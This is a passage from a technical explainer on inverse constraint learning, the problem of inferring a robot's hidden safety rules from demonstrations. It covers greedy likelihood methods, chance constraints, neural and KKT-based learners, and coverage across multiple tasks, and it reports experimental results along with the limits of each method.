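1 − ((i − 1) / i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best possible group of i bans would have removed. The fraction is 75 per cent for two bans and about 70 per cent for three, and it never falls below about 63 per cent.

The guarantee covers only how much probability the bans remove, not whether they are real. Suppose people cross a building by many routes. In the model without constraints, 35 per cent of trajectories pass through the kitchen, 35 per cent through the office, and 30 per cent avoid both. A spiral staircase lies on 40 per cent of trajectories, half of which pass through the kitchen and half through the office. The true rule is that visitors must stay out of the kitchen and the office, so no recording shows anyone in either room or on the staircase.

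The greedy learner bans the staircase first, because that removes the largest share, 40 per cent. It then bans the kitchen, which removes a further 15 per cent, for a total of 55 per cent. This satisfies the guarantee, but banning the two rooms would have removed 70 per cent. With ten demonstrations, that difference makes the recordings about 58 times less likely than under the true rule.

If the learner continues, it bans the office too and reaches 70 per cent. But it never withdraws an earlier selection, so the spurious constraint on the staircase remains. This does no harm to someone who repeats the same crossing, but a robot whose next job is to clean the staircase would refuse. More recordings of visitors who obey the rule would not correct the mistake.

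### When to stop

The learner also needs a rule for when to stop adding bans. Scobee and Sastry decided against a threshold on the likelihood because it depends on the number of demonstrations, even if every demonstration is the same. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(ξ) ln [P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ)]

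P_D is the frequency of each trajectory in the recordings, and P_C is its probability under the model with constraint C. The divergence is zero when the two match. The learner stops when the best remaining ban would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold.

In the courier example, the street has a frequency of 1 in the recordings, so the divergence is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the street. Without any ban, it is −ln 0.119, or 2.13. Forbidding the courtyard reduces it by 2.11, to 0.018. Forbidding the park as well would reduce it by only 0.018, so a learner with a threshold of 0.1 stops before it bans the park. But for the less careful courier, with β half as large, banning the park reduces the divergence by 0.127, which exceeds the threshold, so the learner bans the park too.

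Adding a ban that removes a share m of the remaining probability reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − m), regardless of the number of demonstrations. A threshold of 0.1 therefore means accepting a ban only if it removes more than 9.5 per cent of the remaining probability.

With a single recording of the courier on the street, banning the courtyard reduces the divergence by 2.11, the same as with ten recordings, so the learner adds the ban. But the likelihood ratio is only 8.3, which would raise a rule's probability from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. After 300 demonstrations, a ban that removes 5 per cent of trajectories has a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 million, but the learner still rejects it.

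Rejecting it may be sensible, because the 5 per cent comes from a model that is only roughly right. If the reward function slightly overrates one region of the map, hundreds of demonstrations that avoid that region will produce an enormous likelihood ratio for a rule that doesn't exist. A fixed threshold protects against small errors in the model, but it also makes the learner miss any real rule that people would seldom have broken anyway.

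### What the experiments found

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner by the shortest path, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Some cells have a feature labelled "green" or "blue". The researchers sampled 100 demonstrations from an agent that obeyed a hidden set of constraints on states, actions and features, and set the threshold at 0.1.

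All the constraints the learner selected were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent going from left to right along the bottom of the grid has almost no reason to make that move, so the learner had little reason to infer a ban from its absence. An agent that had to travel from the bottom-right corner to the top-left one would want to make that move at every step, and the learned constraints would allow it.

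They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent samples for each setting. Lowering the threshold raised the share of selected constraints that were false, and adding demonstrations reduced it. With a very low threshold and fewer than ten demonstrations, the model fitted the demonstrations closely but contained many false constraints.

Suppose 9.5 per cent of trajectories would touch a permitted cell, which puts it at the threshold of 0.1. Ten demonstrations would all miss the cell about 37 per cent of the time, while 100 demonstrations would all miss it in about one of every 22,000 sets of that size. If the threshold is 0.01, a cell that only 1 per cent of trajectories touch can qualify for a ban, and ten demonstrations would all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. With dozens of cells on the grid, some will nearly always qualify by chance.

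In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square and considered only constraints that ban entering a cell. They learned the task reward from people who crossed the same space without the obstacle, so they did not have to assume that people prefer short paths.

The learner found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but didn't ban all of its cells. The cells it did ban were enough to make every obstacle cell unlikely on a walk between the same two points. It also banned three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold could have filled in the missing cells, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more spurious ones. The missing cells would matter to a robot that started somewhere else, because its shortest path might enter the obstacle through one of them.

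Besides recordings without violations and actions with certain outcomes, the method needs a complete map with a finite number of states.

### Chance outcomes

The original noisily optimal model makes bad predictions when outcomes depend heavily on luck. Suppose doing a chore the ordinary way earns 0, and a risky shortcut earns 5 points one time in five and loses 5 otherwise. The shortcut loses 3 points on average, so a sensible person would rarely take it. But the model gives each trajectory a weight of exp(R) times the probability of its outcomes. The lucky trajectory has a weight of 0.2 × e⁵, or about 29.7, compared with 1 for the ordinary way. The model therefore predicts that people take the shortcut 97 per cent of the time, as though they could choose its outcome.

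A constraint learner would wrongly infer that the shortcut is forbidden. After ten demonstrations without the shortcut, the likelihood ratio for a ban would be in the hundreds of trillions, although the demonstrators avoided it only because it was risky. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry partly address chance by assuming that the recordings exclude any run that bad luck carried into a forbidden state. They leave the full solution to later work.

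McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replaced the model with one based on maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart had set out in his doctoral thesis in 2010. The demonstrator's choice at each step may depend only on what has already happened. The model calculates two values backwards from the final time:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

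V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

The sum covers only permitted actions, and the probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The average over outcomes is now inside the exponent, so the shortcut has a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05, and people take it about 5 per cent of the time. Ten demonstrations in which nobody takes the shortcut therefore give a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 in favour of a constraint against it.

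When actions have random outcomes, as on a slippery floor, an agent cannot guarantee that it will never enter a dangerous cell. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which permit an action only if its probability of leading to a dangerous state x is at most a tolerance ψ(x). A tolerance of 0 forbids any risk of entering x, and a tolerance of 1 imposes no constraint.

The learner has to infer this tolerance along with the dangerous states. A lower tolerance rules out more actions, so it never lowers the likelihood unless it rules out a demonstration. McPherson and colleagues therefore choose the lowest tolerance that the demonstrations allow, except where that would leave a neighbouring state without a permitted action. If the riskiest thing a friend does on the recordings has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a plate, the learner will normally conclude that anything riskier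 is forbidden. But the chore may not have called for anything riskier, in which case the learner is again forbidding actions only because it never saw them.

To rank the candidates, they calculate F, which is exp(V) at the starting state with the new constraint divided by exp(V) there without it. Adding the constraint makes each demonstration 1/F times as likely, so they choose the candidate with the smallest F. When outcomes are certain, F is 1 − m, as in the original method. The algorithm finds F for all candidates in the same backward pass that gives the values, and the researchers show that computation grows with the number of states and actions just as it did before.

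McPherson and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. Each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in one of the seven other directions, and the tolerance for every dangerous cell was 25 per cent. Walking next to a dangerous cell was allowed because the chance of slipping into it was about 1.4 per cent, but stepping towards it was not. The first three selections raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains shrank after the fourth. They report that the learner had recovered the true constraints by the fifth selection. The sixth was spurious. The learner banned a cell on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and missed constraints beyond that area.

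### Learned constraints and the alternating loop

Both methods need a finite list of states, but a robot's joint positions and speeds are continuous. The simulated Ant robot has 113 numbers in its state and 8 in its action. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of bans with a neural network ζ(s, a) that outputs a value between 0 and 1. An output near 1 means the network classes the state–action pair as permitted. The product of the outputs at every step of a trajectory, ζ(ξ), replaces the indicator 1_C(ξ) in the likelihood.

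Training changes the network's weights θ in whichever direction raises the likelihood. The reward of the demonstrations drops out because it doesn't depend on θ, which leaves

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇ ln ζ(ξᵢ) − E[∇ ln ζ(ξ)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and the expectation covers trajectories of a policy that seeks the task reward under the current constraint. The first term raises the network's output along the demonstrations. The second, which comes from Z, lowers it along the policy's own trajectories. When the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the two terms cancel.

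The learner needs a new policy each time the constraint changes, so training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Train a policy to earn as much task reward as possible while the expected cost, 1 − ζ, stays under a small limit.
2. Sample trajectories from this policy and adjust the network so that it permits the demonstrations and penalises the places where only the policy goes.

In the courier example, the policy would first head for the courtyard. The network would then learn to penalise the courtyard, and the next policy would take the street, as the demonstrators do. Like the forward pass in Scobee and Sastry's method, the policy shows where an agent under the current constraint would go. It doesn't need the transition probabilities because it is learned by trial and error in a simulator.

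A neural network can also end up with the trivial solution, so Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for outputs below 1 along the sampled trajectories. Training a new policy for every small change in the network would take too long, so they reuse trajectories from an older policy, reweighted to fit the current network, until the old and new policies differ too much. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, both measures were important.

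Like Ant, HalfCheetah had to stay out of a region behind its starting point, although both robots find it easier to move backwards than forwards. In a third task, an agent was meant to drive clockwise round a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. Without constraints, it moved back and forth on one tile and scored more than the demonstrator, who drove round the track. The researchers also tried a plain classifier, trained to tell the demonstrations from the trajectories of an unconstrained agent. Agents that followed this classifier did much worse than those trained with the alternating loop, probably because an agent kept out of one forbidden area looks for another way to earn the reward, and the plain classifier was never trained on the trajectories that result.

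### How the loop performs today

Liu and colleagues point out that the loop's two gradient terms conflict wherever the policy and the demonstrations visit the same states. One term marks those states as permitted and the other as forbidden, which slows training and can make the network misclassify safe states. In response, Peng and Billard (2024) identify the states they can reliably regard as forbidden before they train the classifier. Other researchers have combined neural constraints with causal entropy, or have estimated a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best one.

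Papadopoulos and Vouros object to multiplying the network's outputs along a trajectory. If each step has an output of 0.99, the product over 200 steps is only 0.13, so a long but harmless trajectory can look forbidden. They also warn that a high reward can lead the agent to take steps with outputs of about 0.5, even though some of those steps are unsafe.

Papadopoulos and Vouros retested the method of Anwar and colleagues on simulated robots, using two groups of settings. For each task, people recorded 40 demonstrations with a keyboard. None of the demonstrations broke the safety rules, so their cost was zero. The table compares the method's average cost with that of unconstrained PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm the method runs on.

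| Task | Settings | Cost with learned constraint | Cost with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | A | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | B | 42.8 | 57.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | A | 177.9 | 250.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | B | 34.1 | 408.7 |
| Press buttons with a car | A | 222.0 | 460.5 |
| Press buttons with a car | B | 145.9 | 431.8 |

In the obstacle task, the learned constraint made no difference under settings A. Under settings B the cost was lower, but it varied so much between three training runs (a standard deviation of 35) that the improvement may be due to chance, and the robot's average reward was slightly below zero. The clearest improvement came in the boundary task under settings B, where the cost fell by more than 90 per cent, but the robot still earned only 8.2 points, compared with 24.3 for the people who gave the demonstrations.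 The original tests with HalfCheetah and Ant also used a boundary as the constraint.

Papadopoulos and Vouros were promoting a rival method, and they tuned most of the older method's settings only on the obstacle task. Their own method had a cost of 34.2 on that task, lower than the alternatives but still far from zero. A later version of the loop that estimates a distribution over constraints did well on the boundary task, with a cost of 5.5 and slightly more reward than the human demonstrators. On the obstacle task, it did no better than the method of Anwar and colleagues. These results suggest that the loop can find one large forbidden region but has trouble with many small ones, at least when it learns from only 40 human demonstrations.

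*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version of the loop from Kim and colleagues' multi-task work. An outer step fits a classifier that separates the states the learned policy visits from those the demonstrator visits, and an inner step retrains the policy under the resulting constraint. Using multiple tasks is one remedy for constraints that forbid too much.

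Zhang and colleagues note that methods in this family offer few guarantees that the recovered constraint is accurate. The main version for fixed datasets needs no trial and error during training, but it still relies on recordings from policies that may have broken the rule, and these can be dangerous to collect. Their alternative uses a condition from optimisation theory. If a demonstrated trajectory is the best one available in its neighbourhood, and a small change would earn more reward, some constraint must be blocking that change.

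Zhang and colleagues train a neural constraint to satisfy this condition along the demonstrations. They also treat the higher-reward trajectories that their learned model generates as examples of forbidden behaviour. In simulations, the method recovered constraints more accurately than existing methods for fixed datasets and needed only safe recordings. But it relies heavily on the demonstrator having found the best trajectory nearby. If the demonstrator overlooked a small, safe improvement, the method can mistake that improvement for forbidden behaviour.

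## What the demonstrator gave up by complying

Obeying a rule often means giving up some reward. The courier who took the street instead of the courtyard arrived two minutes later. Those two minutes are the forgone gain, the extra task reward the courier would have earned by breaking the rule. Maximum-likelihood methods use such gains to estimate how often people would have taken each route. Under the stricter assumption that the courier always takes the best route the rules allow, a single forgone gain proves that a rule exists. If the courtyard is passable and faster but the courier takes the street, some rule must forbid the courtyard.

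This strict argument is the noisily optimal model with the noise removed. If there are only two routes and the avoided one would have earned g more, one recording gives a likelihood ratio of 1 + exp(βg) in favour of a ban. With g = 2, the ratio is 8.4 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 5, and it grows without limit as β rises. If the two routes are equally good, the ratio is 2 at any β. If the avoided route is worse, the ratio falls towards 1 as β rises. The strict argument supports no conclusion in the last two cases.

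### From better trajectories to forbidden cells

Chou and colleagues turned the argument into a procedure in 2018. Their learner knows the cost of a trajectory (they minimise cost instead of maximising reward), how the system moves, the limits of its controls, and the start and goal of each task. An optimal demonstration ξ* then defines a set of trajectories that must all break the unknown constraint:

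{ ξ : cost(ξ) < cost(ξ*), and ξ obeys every known constraint }

This set is usually too large to list, so they draw samples from it with a method called hit-and-run. The sampler starts with one trajectory in the set, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it in the set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set. The trajectories are only computed, so no robot has to carry out an unsafe one.

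The learner then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. Every demonstration adds the condition

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells it visits

and every cheaper trajectory adds the condition

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells it visits.

Finding zeros and ones that meet all the conditions at once is an integer program, for which standard solvers exist.

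### Which step was to blame

A trajectory that is better by the demonstrator's own objective must break the constraint somewhere, but the learner can't tell where from this alone. Suppose a shortcut crosses cells a, b and c, and the demonstrator takes a longer way round. The learner can conclude only that at least one of the three cells is forbidden, or O(a) + O(b) + O(c) ≥ 1. This rules out just one of the eight ways to label the cells, the one in which all three are permitted. If the demonstrator passes through a and c on another errand, both must be permitted, so b is forbidden.

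The deduction assumes that the same rule holds on both errands and applies to cells one at a time. Suppose a is a muddy flower bed, c is a carpet, and the real rule is not to bring mud onto the carpet. On the second errand, the demonstrator crosses the carpet before the flower bed, which the rule allows. The learner would then wrongly infer that b is forbidden. Chou and colleagues note that the program can also handle rules about whole trajectories, but the designer would need to know that such a rule might exist.

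A long shortcut that crosses 20 cells of unknown status rules out only one of about a million possible labellings, the one in which all 20 cells are allowed. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short piece of it. If changing a single step improves the trajectory's score on the task objective, the new step must be forbidden, which can halve the number of possible constraints. Sampling short pieces on their own works when the score adds up step by step, because improving a piece then improves the whole trajectory.

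The test used a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there were about 34 million possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding the better-scoring trajectories that the demonstrator did not take left three. The three sets differ in only two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. No further task could separate them, because every better-scoring path through one of the two cells also crosses the other.

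When several sets remain, the learner can still find the cells they share. To test a cell, it marks the cell as permitted and runs the solver again. If no labelling fits the data, the cell must be forbidden, provided the assumptions about the demonstrator and the task hold.

### Constraints that leave no trace

Chou and colleagues also proved that if the system moves at most a distance Δx in one step, this method lets the learner be certain only about forbidden states within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. To conclude that a particular state on a shortcut is forbidden, the learner must know that all the others are permitted, including those just before and after it. The forbidden state is therefore at most one step from a permitted one. If a robot moves up to 10 centimetres at a time, the learner can be certain only about the outer 10 centimetres of a sofa. Knowing that the whole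 strip is forbidden would be enough to keep the same robot off the sofa, since the robot could not step over it.

But the learner may not be able to establish even the edge. If the demonstrator is trying to take the shortest path, no route is better than a straight line, so a person who walks straight past a flower bed reveals nothing about whether walking on it is allowed. For a similar reason, the learner in the experiments couldn't prove that the parts of the forbidden region behind long straight edges were forbidden. The learner also can't find a better trajectory if the system's dynamics allow only one way to get from start to goal.

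More generally, this kind of evidence can't reveal a constraint if the demonstrator gave up nothing by obeying it. A friend clearing the table would not finish any sooner by reading the letters on it, so however many chores the learner watches, it will never find a forgone gain that suggests the letters are private. Chou and colleagues observe that some cost functions reveal more than others. A friend in a hurry would give up more by carrying plates carefully than one with a free evening, and would therefore provide better evidence that plates must be carried carefully.

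Knowing what kind of rule to look for can make up for some of the missing evidence. In one test, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground and avoided slopes steeper than a set limit. The learner recovered the limit exactly from a single trajectory because the designers had told it to look for a rule about slope. A forbidden shortcut over one steep place therefore counted as evidence about equally steep places everywhere.

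Knowing the forbidden region's shape helps in the same way. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the grid with shapes such as boxes. If the forbidden region is a single box and two points are known to be forbidden, so is every point in the box that has those two as opposite corners. The learner treats a state as certainly forbidden only if every box that fits the data contains it. Two demonstrations were enough to recover limits on how fast a simulated quadrotor could rotate, and seven for limits on the position and tilt of a robot arm's hand, as when it carries a cup to someone.

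The researchers chose these demonstrations to be informative, which people doing chores don't try to be. In another test, with a U-shaped region, randomly chosen demonstrations also revealed the constraint, but the learner needed more of them. The guarantee also fails if the designer allows too few boxes. Data alone can't establish how many boxes are enough, because part of the constraint may never have affected what the demonstrator did.

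### Learning from unlabelled states

A grid becomes unmanageable when states have many dimensions, and designers do not always know the shape of the constraint. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, train a neural network instead. Like Anwar and colleagues, they alternate between training a policy and updating the constraint, but they interpret the policy's trajectories differently. A policy that gets more reward than the demonstrator has probably broken the rule somewhere, but most of the states it visited may be permitted. Peng and Billard therefore treat those states as unlabelled and only the demonstrated states as known to be permitted.

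Their network estimates the probability that a sample from state s came from a demonstration and so carries a label. They assume that every permitted state has the same chance f of carrying one. It follows that

P(labelled | s) = f × P(permitted | s)

A state is therefore more likely permitted than forbidden when the network's output is above 0.5f. Suppose the demonstrator and the policy both use a doorway, and 40 of 100 samples there come from demonstrations, so the output is 0.4. The usual threshold of 0.5 would classify the doorway as forbidden, but with f = 0.4 the threshold is 0.2, and the doorway is permitted.

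The assumption requires the policy and the demonstrator to behave alike outside the forbidden region, but a detour around that region also changes which permitted places the demonstrator visits. In the shortcut example, only b is forbidden, but a demonstrator who avoids it also misses a and c. Until another demonstration enters those two cells, all the samples there come from the policy, so the network will tend to classify all three cells as forbidden. The integer program would not determine which of the three are forbidden.

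Peng and Billard's method is also less strict about what counts as a better trajectory, keeping any whose reward is no more than one standard deviation below the demonstrators' average. The demonstrators may therefore have given up no reward by avoiding some of these trajectories.

A network trained in rounds can also forget forbidden areas it learned earlier. Once the policy avoids an area, its new trajectories no longer enter it, and later updates may mark it as permitted again. Peng and Billard save the states that the network most confidently classes as forbidden and reuse them in later rounds. They tested the method with a point-shaped robot on two tasks, each with 20 demonstrations from a trained agent. In one, walls kept the robot from completing a circle, and in the other it had to go around an obstacle. The method located the forbidden regions more accurately than Anwar and colleagues'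 method, and its policies broke the true constraint less often, but it also marked some permitted areas as forbidden.

Peng and Billard measured accuracy by intersection over union, the area that is both predicted and truly forbidden divided by the area that is either. By this measure, in Anwar and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, the plain classifier had learned the forbidden region about as well as the method that had seemed much better. The classifier's output was 0.5 in states that both the agent and the demonstrator visited, and the training procedure counted this as a cost, so the penalty kept growing and held the agent's reward down. After Peng and Billard lowered the classifier's threshold to 0.2, its agent earned about as much reward as the other method's agent. An agent's reward can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the constraint it follows.

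### The optimality conditions

Instead of sampling better trajectories, a learner can use the optimality condition from the previous section, that some constraint must be blocking any small change that would earn more reward. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions put this into symbols. For a single choice x with reward r(x) and a constraint c(x) ≤ 0, they are

c(x) ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λ c(x) = 0

∇r(x) = λ ∇c(x)

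where ∇ is the gradient and λ is a number called a multiplier. Because λ c(x) must be zero, λ can be positive only where the constraint binds, meaning that x lies exactly on the limit. Anywhere else, the last equation requires the reward to be flat.

Suppose a driver prefers to travel at 120 km/h, with reward −(v − 120)², but drives at 100. At that speed, the reward rises at a rate of 40 per extra km/h. If the speed limit is 100, then c(v) = v − 100 and the equation gives λ = 40. The multiplier is thus the rate at which the driver's reward would rise if the limit were raised. If the driver instead prefers 80 and drives at 80, the reward is flat there and λ is zero. The learner can then infer only that any limit is at least 80 km/h.

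A movement over time needs a multiplier λₜ for the constraint at each step, and another, νₜ, for the equation of motion xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where u is the action. Zhang and colleagues combine them in the function

L = Σₜ [−r(xₜ, uₜ) + λₜ c(xₜ, uₜ)] + Σₜ νₜᵀ (xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ))

and require its gradient with respect to the states and actions to be zero. The ν terms are needed because changing one action also changes the states that follow.

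These conditions compare a demonstration only with small changes to it. A courier who has never heard of the courtyard can therefore still satisfy them on the street, whereas a sampler that found the courtyard would wrongly infer a rule against it. But if the courtyard really is forbidden and the courier never goes near it, the conditions give no information about that rule.

When the form of the constraint is known and only one number is missing, the optimality conditions can recover that number from very little data. From one trajectory of the simulated HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues estimated the edge of the forbidden region at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For an Ant robot with the same rule, they estimated −2.05, which would forbid almost a whole unit of permitted ground. They attribute the larger error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

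### Counterfactual KKT

If the form of the constraint is unknown, the conditions are too weak on their own, because the learner can check them only where the demonstrator went. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Counterfactual KKT, which adds imagined trajectories near the demonstrations. The method has five steps:

1. Train a model of the system's movements on the safe demonstrations.
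2. Take 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration and add random noise to the actions.
3. Use the model to predict where the altered actions lead, and where the original ones lead.
4. Compare the two predicted rewards, including an estimate of what the demonstrator could still earn from each final state.
5. If the altered version earns more, treat it as a violation, and train a neural constraint to give it a high value while meeting the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

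The estimate in step 4 prevents the method from rewarding reckless actions. A walking robot that lunges forward briefly gains distance, but it may then fall and earn no more reward.

Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma to justify step 5. If the altered version has a higher total than the original, which they call a positive advantage, it must break the constraint within those 24 steps. Suppose it did not. If there is no permitted way to continue from its final state, its total is minus infinity, so it can't be higher. If there is one, the demonstrator could have earned more by following the altered actions and then continuing in the best permitted way, which an optimal demonstrator would have done.

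The lemma requires a perfect model, exact estimates of later reward and a globally optimal demonstrator. Global optimality is a much stronger requirement than the local optimality that the KKT conditions use, and it brings back the problem of the courier who doesn't know about the courtyard. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the assumptions to hold exactly, so they checked the selected trajectories against the true constraints on five simulated robot tasks. Between 92 and 100 per cent contained a violation.

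These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much the advantage test contributed. The noise in these tasks had a standard deviation of 2 and the actions had to lie between −1 and 1, so more than half of the altered actions ended up at one of the limits. Many of these actions might have broken the constraint whether or not they passed the test. Zhang and colleagues compared the selected trajectories with other recorded behaviour, not with the altered trajectories that failed the test.

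Here too, it is unclear which steps are to blame. The lemma implies that at least one of the 24 steps violates the constraint, but training raises the average constraint value over all of them. On the Hopper task, about a quarter of the states in the selected trajectories were permitted.

### How well it works

The main comparison was with ICSDICE, Quan and colleagues' method for fixed datasets, which also learns from recordings that may break the constraint. It looks for unsafe regions by constructing patterns of behaviour with higher reward than the demonstrator's. Another baseline, SMODICE, is an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to produce a constraint.

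In four two-dimensional mazes, Counterfactual KKT had a mean intersection over union of 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. The two baselines received an extra 7,000 recorded steps, some of which could be unsafe. For this measure, the researchers counted the highest-scoring 15 per cent of each method's map as forbidden, so the scores show how well each method located the forbidden region but not whether it could judge the region's size.

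A planner also spent less time in forbidden areas when it used the new method's maps instead of ICSDICE's. The share of steps that broke the constraint fell from 17.4 to 4.2 per cent in one maze and from 14.0 to 8.0 per cent in another. With the true map, the planner never broke the constraint in the second maze.

On the five robot tasks, there were 34.6 to 96.8 per cent fewer violations than with ICSDICE. The table gives the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode.

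| Task | Hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint limit | Sum of four joint velocities at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot-joint angle within 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | No further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The HalfCheetah result could be due to chance, since the standard deviations over ten runs were 59 and 49. On the Walker task, SMODICE had fewer violations than either method but earned much less reward. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 safe steps, while the baselines also used 200,000 steps of mixed behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues used the mixed data for every method when training robots to follow the constraints. Someone with only safe data could learn the constraints this way but would have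 to train the robot differently.

They also tested the two parts of the method separately. In the mixed recordings for the Ant with a speed limit, the true constraint permitted 77 per cent of steps. A constraint trained only on the imagined trajectories permitted none, one trained only on the KKT conditions permitted 99 per cent, and the full method permitted 68 per cent. On all five tasks, the full method permitted fewer steps than the true constraint did. The gap was largest for Hopper, where the method permitted 24 per cent of steps and the true constraint permitted 45 per cent, so the method must have rejected at least about 47 per cent of the truly permitted steps.

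The method needs an accurate reward function, including an accurate gradient, which describes how reward changes with small changes in behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true HalfCheetah reward with a network trained only to predict its values, violations rose from 54 to 134 steps per episode. Training the network to match the reward's gradient as well reduced violations to 51 steps, but that required knowing the true gradient.

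The method also simplifies the KKT conditions, because applying them to whole trajectories made training break down on two tasks and severely reduced reward on the others. It instead checks each step separately and sets the multipliers by a fixed formula. This loses part of the connection between an action and its later consequences, which matters when a demonstrator gives up reward now to avoid a violation several steps ahead.

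## Telling the untried from the forbidden

The friend who cleared the table also stayed out of the hall, which didn't make the chore any harder. A learner therefore can't tell from more recordings of the same chore whether the hall was off limits or just not needed. To learn that going there is permitted, it has to see someone do it.

Coverage is the share of permissible situations that the demonstrations visit. Suppose a kitchen has 200 permissible situations and 10 forbidden ones, and the friend enters 30 of the permissible ones while clearing the table, so coverage is 15 per cent. Only 10 of the 180 situations the friend never entered are forbidden, so a learner that banned everything untried would be wrong about 94 per cent of its bans. At 95 per cent coverage, it would still be wrong about half of them.

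Repeating the same chore hardly raises coverage, but adding different chores does. If ten different chores each took the friend through a random 15 per cent of the permissible situations, together they would cover about 80 per cent. Real chores overlap more than random samples would, because nearly all of them involve the sink, so their combined coverage would be lower.

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 methods and marks only six as suited to demonstrations that cover part of the environment. The imagined trajectories of Zhang and colleagues make up for some of the missing data, but they are all examples of behaviour to forbid, so they can't show that the hall is allowed.

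### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues raise coverage by pooling demonstrations of several tasks that share the same rules. Their method is easiest to follow with one task first. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of f over the T steps of a run under policy π, and let π_E be the demonstrator's policy. The learner looks for a policy that solves

minimise J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

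subject to J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ 0 for every candidate constraint c

The policy should therefore earn as much task reward as possible while being at least as safe as the demonstrator under every candidate. Kim and colleagues treat this as a game with two alternating moves:

1. Train a policy to maximise the task reward, with a cost under the current constraint no higher than the demonstrator's.
2. Choose the constraint that makes the policies trained so far look most costly compared with the demonstrator. A regularisation term keeps this choice from swinging between rounds.

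Suppose the first policy tosses plates on every run and enters the hall on one run in 100, because it sometimes acts at random. The friend does neither. A ban on tossing gives a cost gap of 1, and a ban on both tossing and entering the hall gives a gap of 1.01. The learner picks the second constraint because its gap is larger, although the hall is harmless. Kim and colleagues point out that common training methods encourage random variation, which gives the policy some chance of visiting every reachable state. The learner can then increase the gap by forbidding every state the demonstrator didn't visit, which is the trivial solution again.

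They prove that, with enough rounds, one of the learned constraints gives a policy that earns at least the demonstrator's reward with almost no extra true cost. The demonstrator need not be optimal. The guarantee applies only to the demonstrated task, and a constraint that bans the hall can satisfy it.

One task can be enough if the set of candidate constraints is very narrow. In one test, an Ant robot had a speed limit of 0.75, and the learner was given the constraint's form, a threshold on speed. After ten rounds, its estimate was off by 0.006. Kim and colleagues' version of the method by Chou and colleagues was off by 0.246, but that version used a different sampler and solver from the original.

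With several tasks, each task k has its own reward rₖ and policy πₖ, but all the policies face the same constraint. Before the game starts, the learner discards any candidate constraint that assigns the demonstrator a positive total cost on any task. If the second chore is to fetch a bowl from the hall, the friend enters the hall, so the learner discards the ban on entering it but keeps the ban on tossing plates.

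### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task version with an Ant robot in a simulated maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but received a penalty of 1 for each step it spent doing so. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the right-hand column and two possible starting points on the left. The demonstrators were agents trained with the true walls, which the learner never encountered.

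A network trained on one task learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. The network trained on all ten approximately recovered the maze. Its policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations after one round, but the map of the walls took longer to become accurate.

The researchers also trained ten separate networks, one for each task, and combined their outputs. Neither the average nor the maximum gave a reasonable map. If only one task uses a certain corridor, the other nine networks may all mark it as forbidden. The average output is then 0.9, above the threshold of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. Taking the lowest output would open the corridor, but it would also open any wall that even one network failed to mark. Pooling the data before training avoids this problem because the training data then include the one task in which the demonstrator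 used the corridor.

All ten tasks were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would do with a new goal. And because every route led from left to right, a dead end that was no use for reaching the right-hand column would remain untried however many demonstrations of these tasks the learner had.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give a condition for recovering the true constraint everywhere. They describe each demonstrator by how often it uses each state–action pair. The demonstrator's total cost is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the pair's unknown cost. If the constraint kept the demonstrator from getting more reward, this total equals the limit, which gives one equation for the unknown costs.

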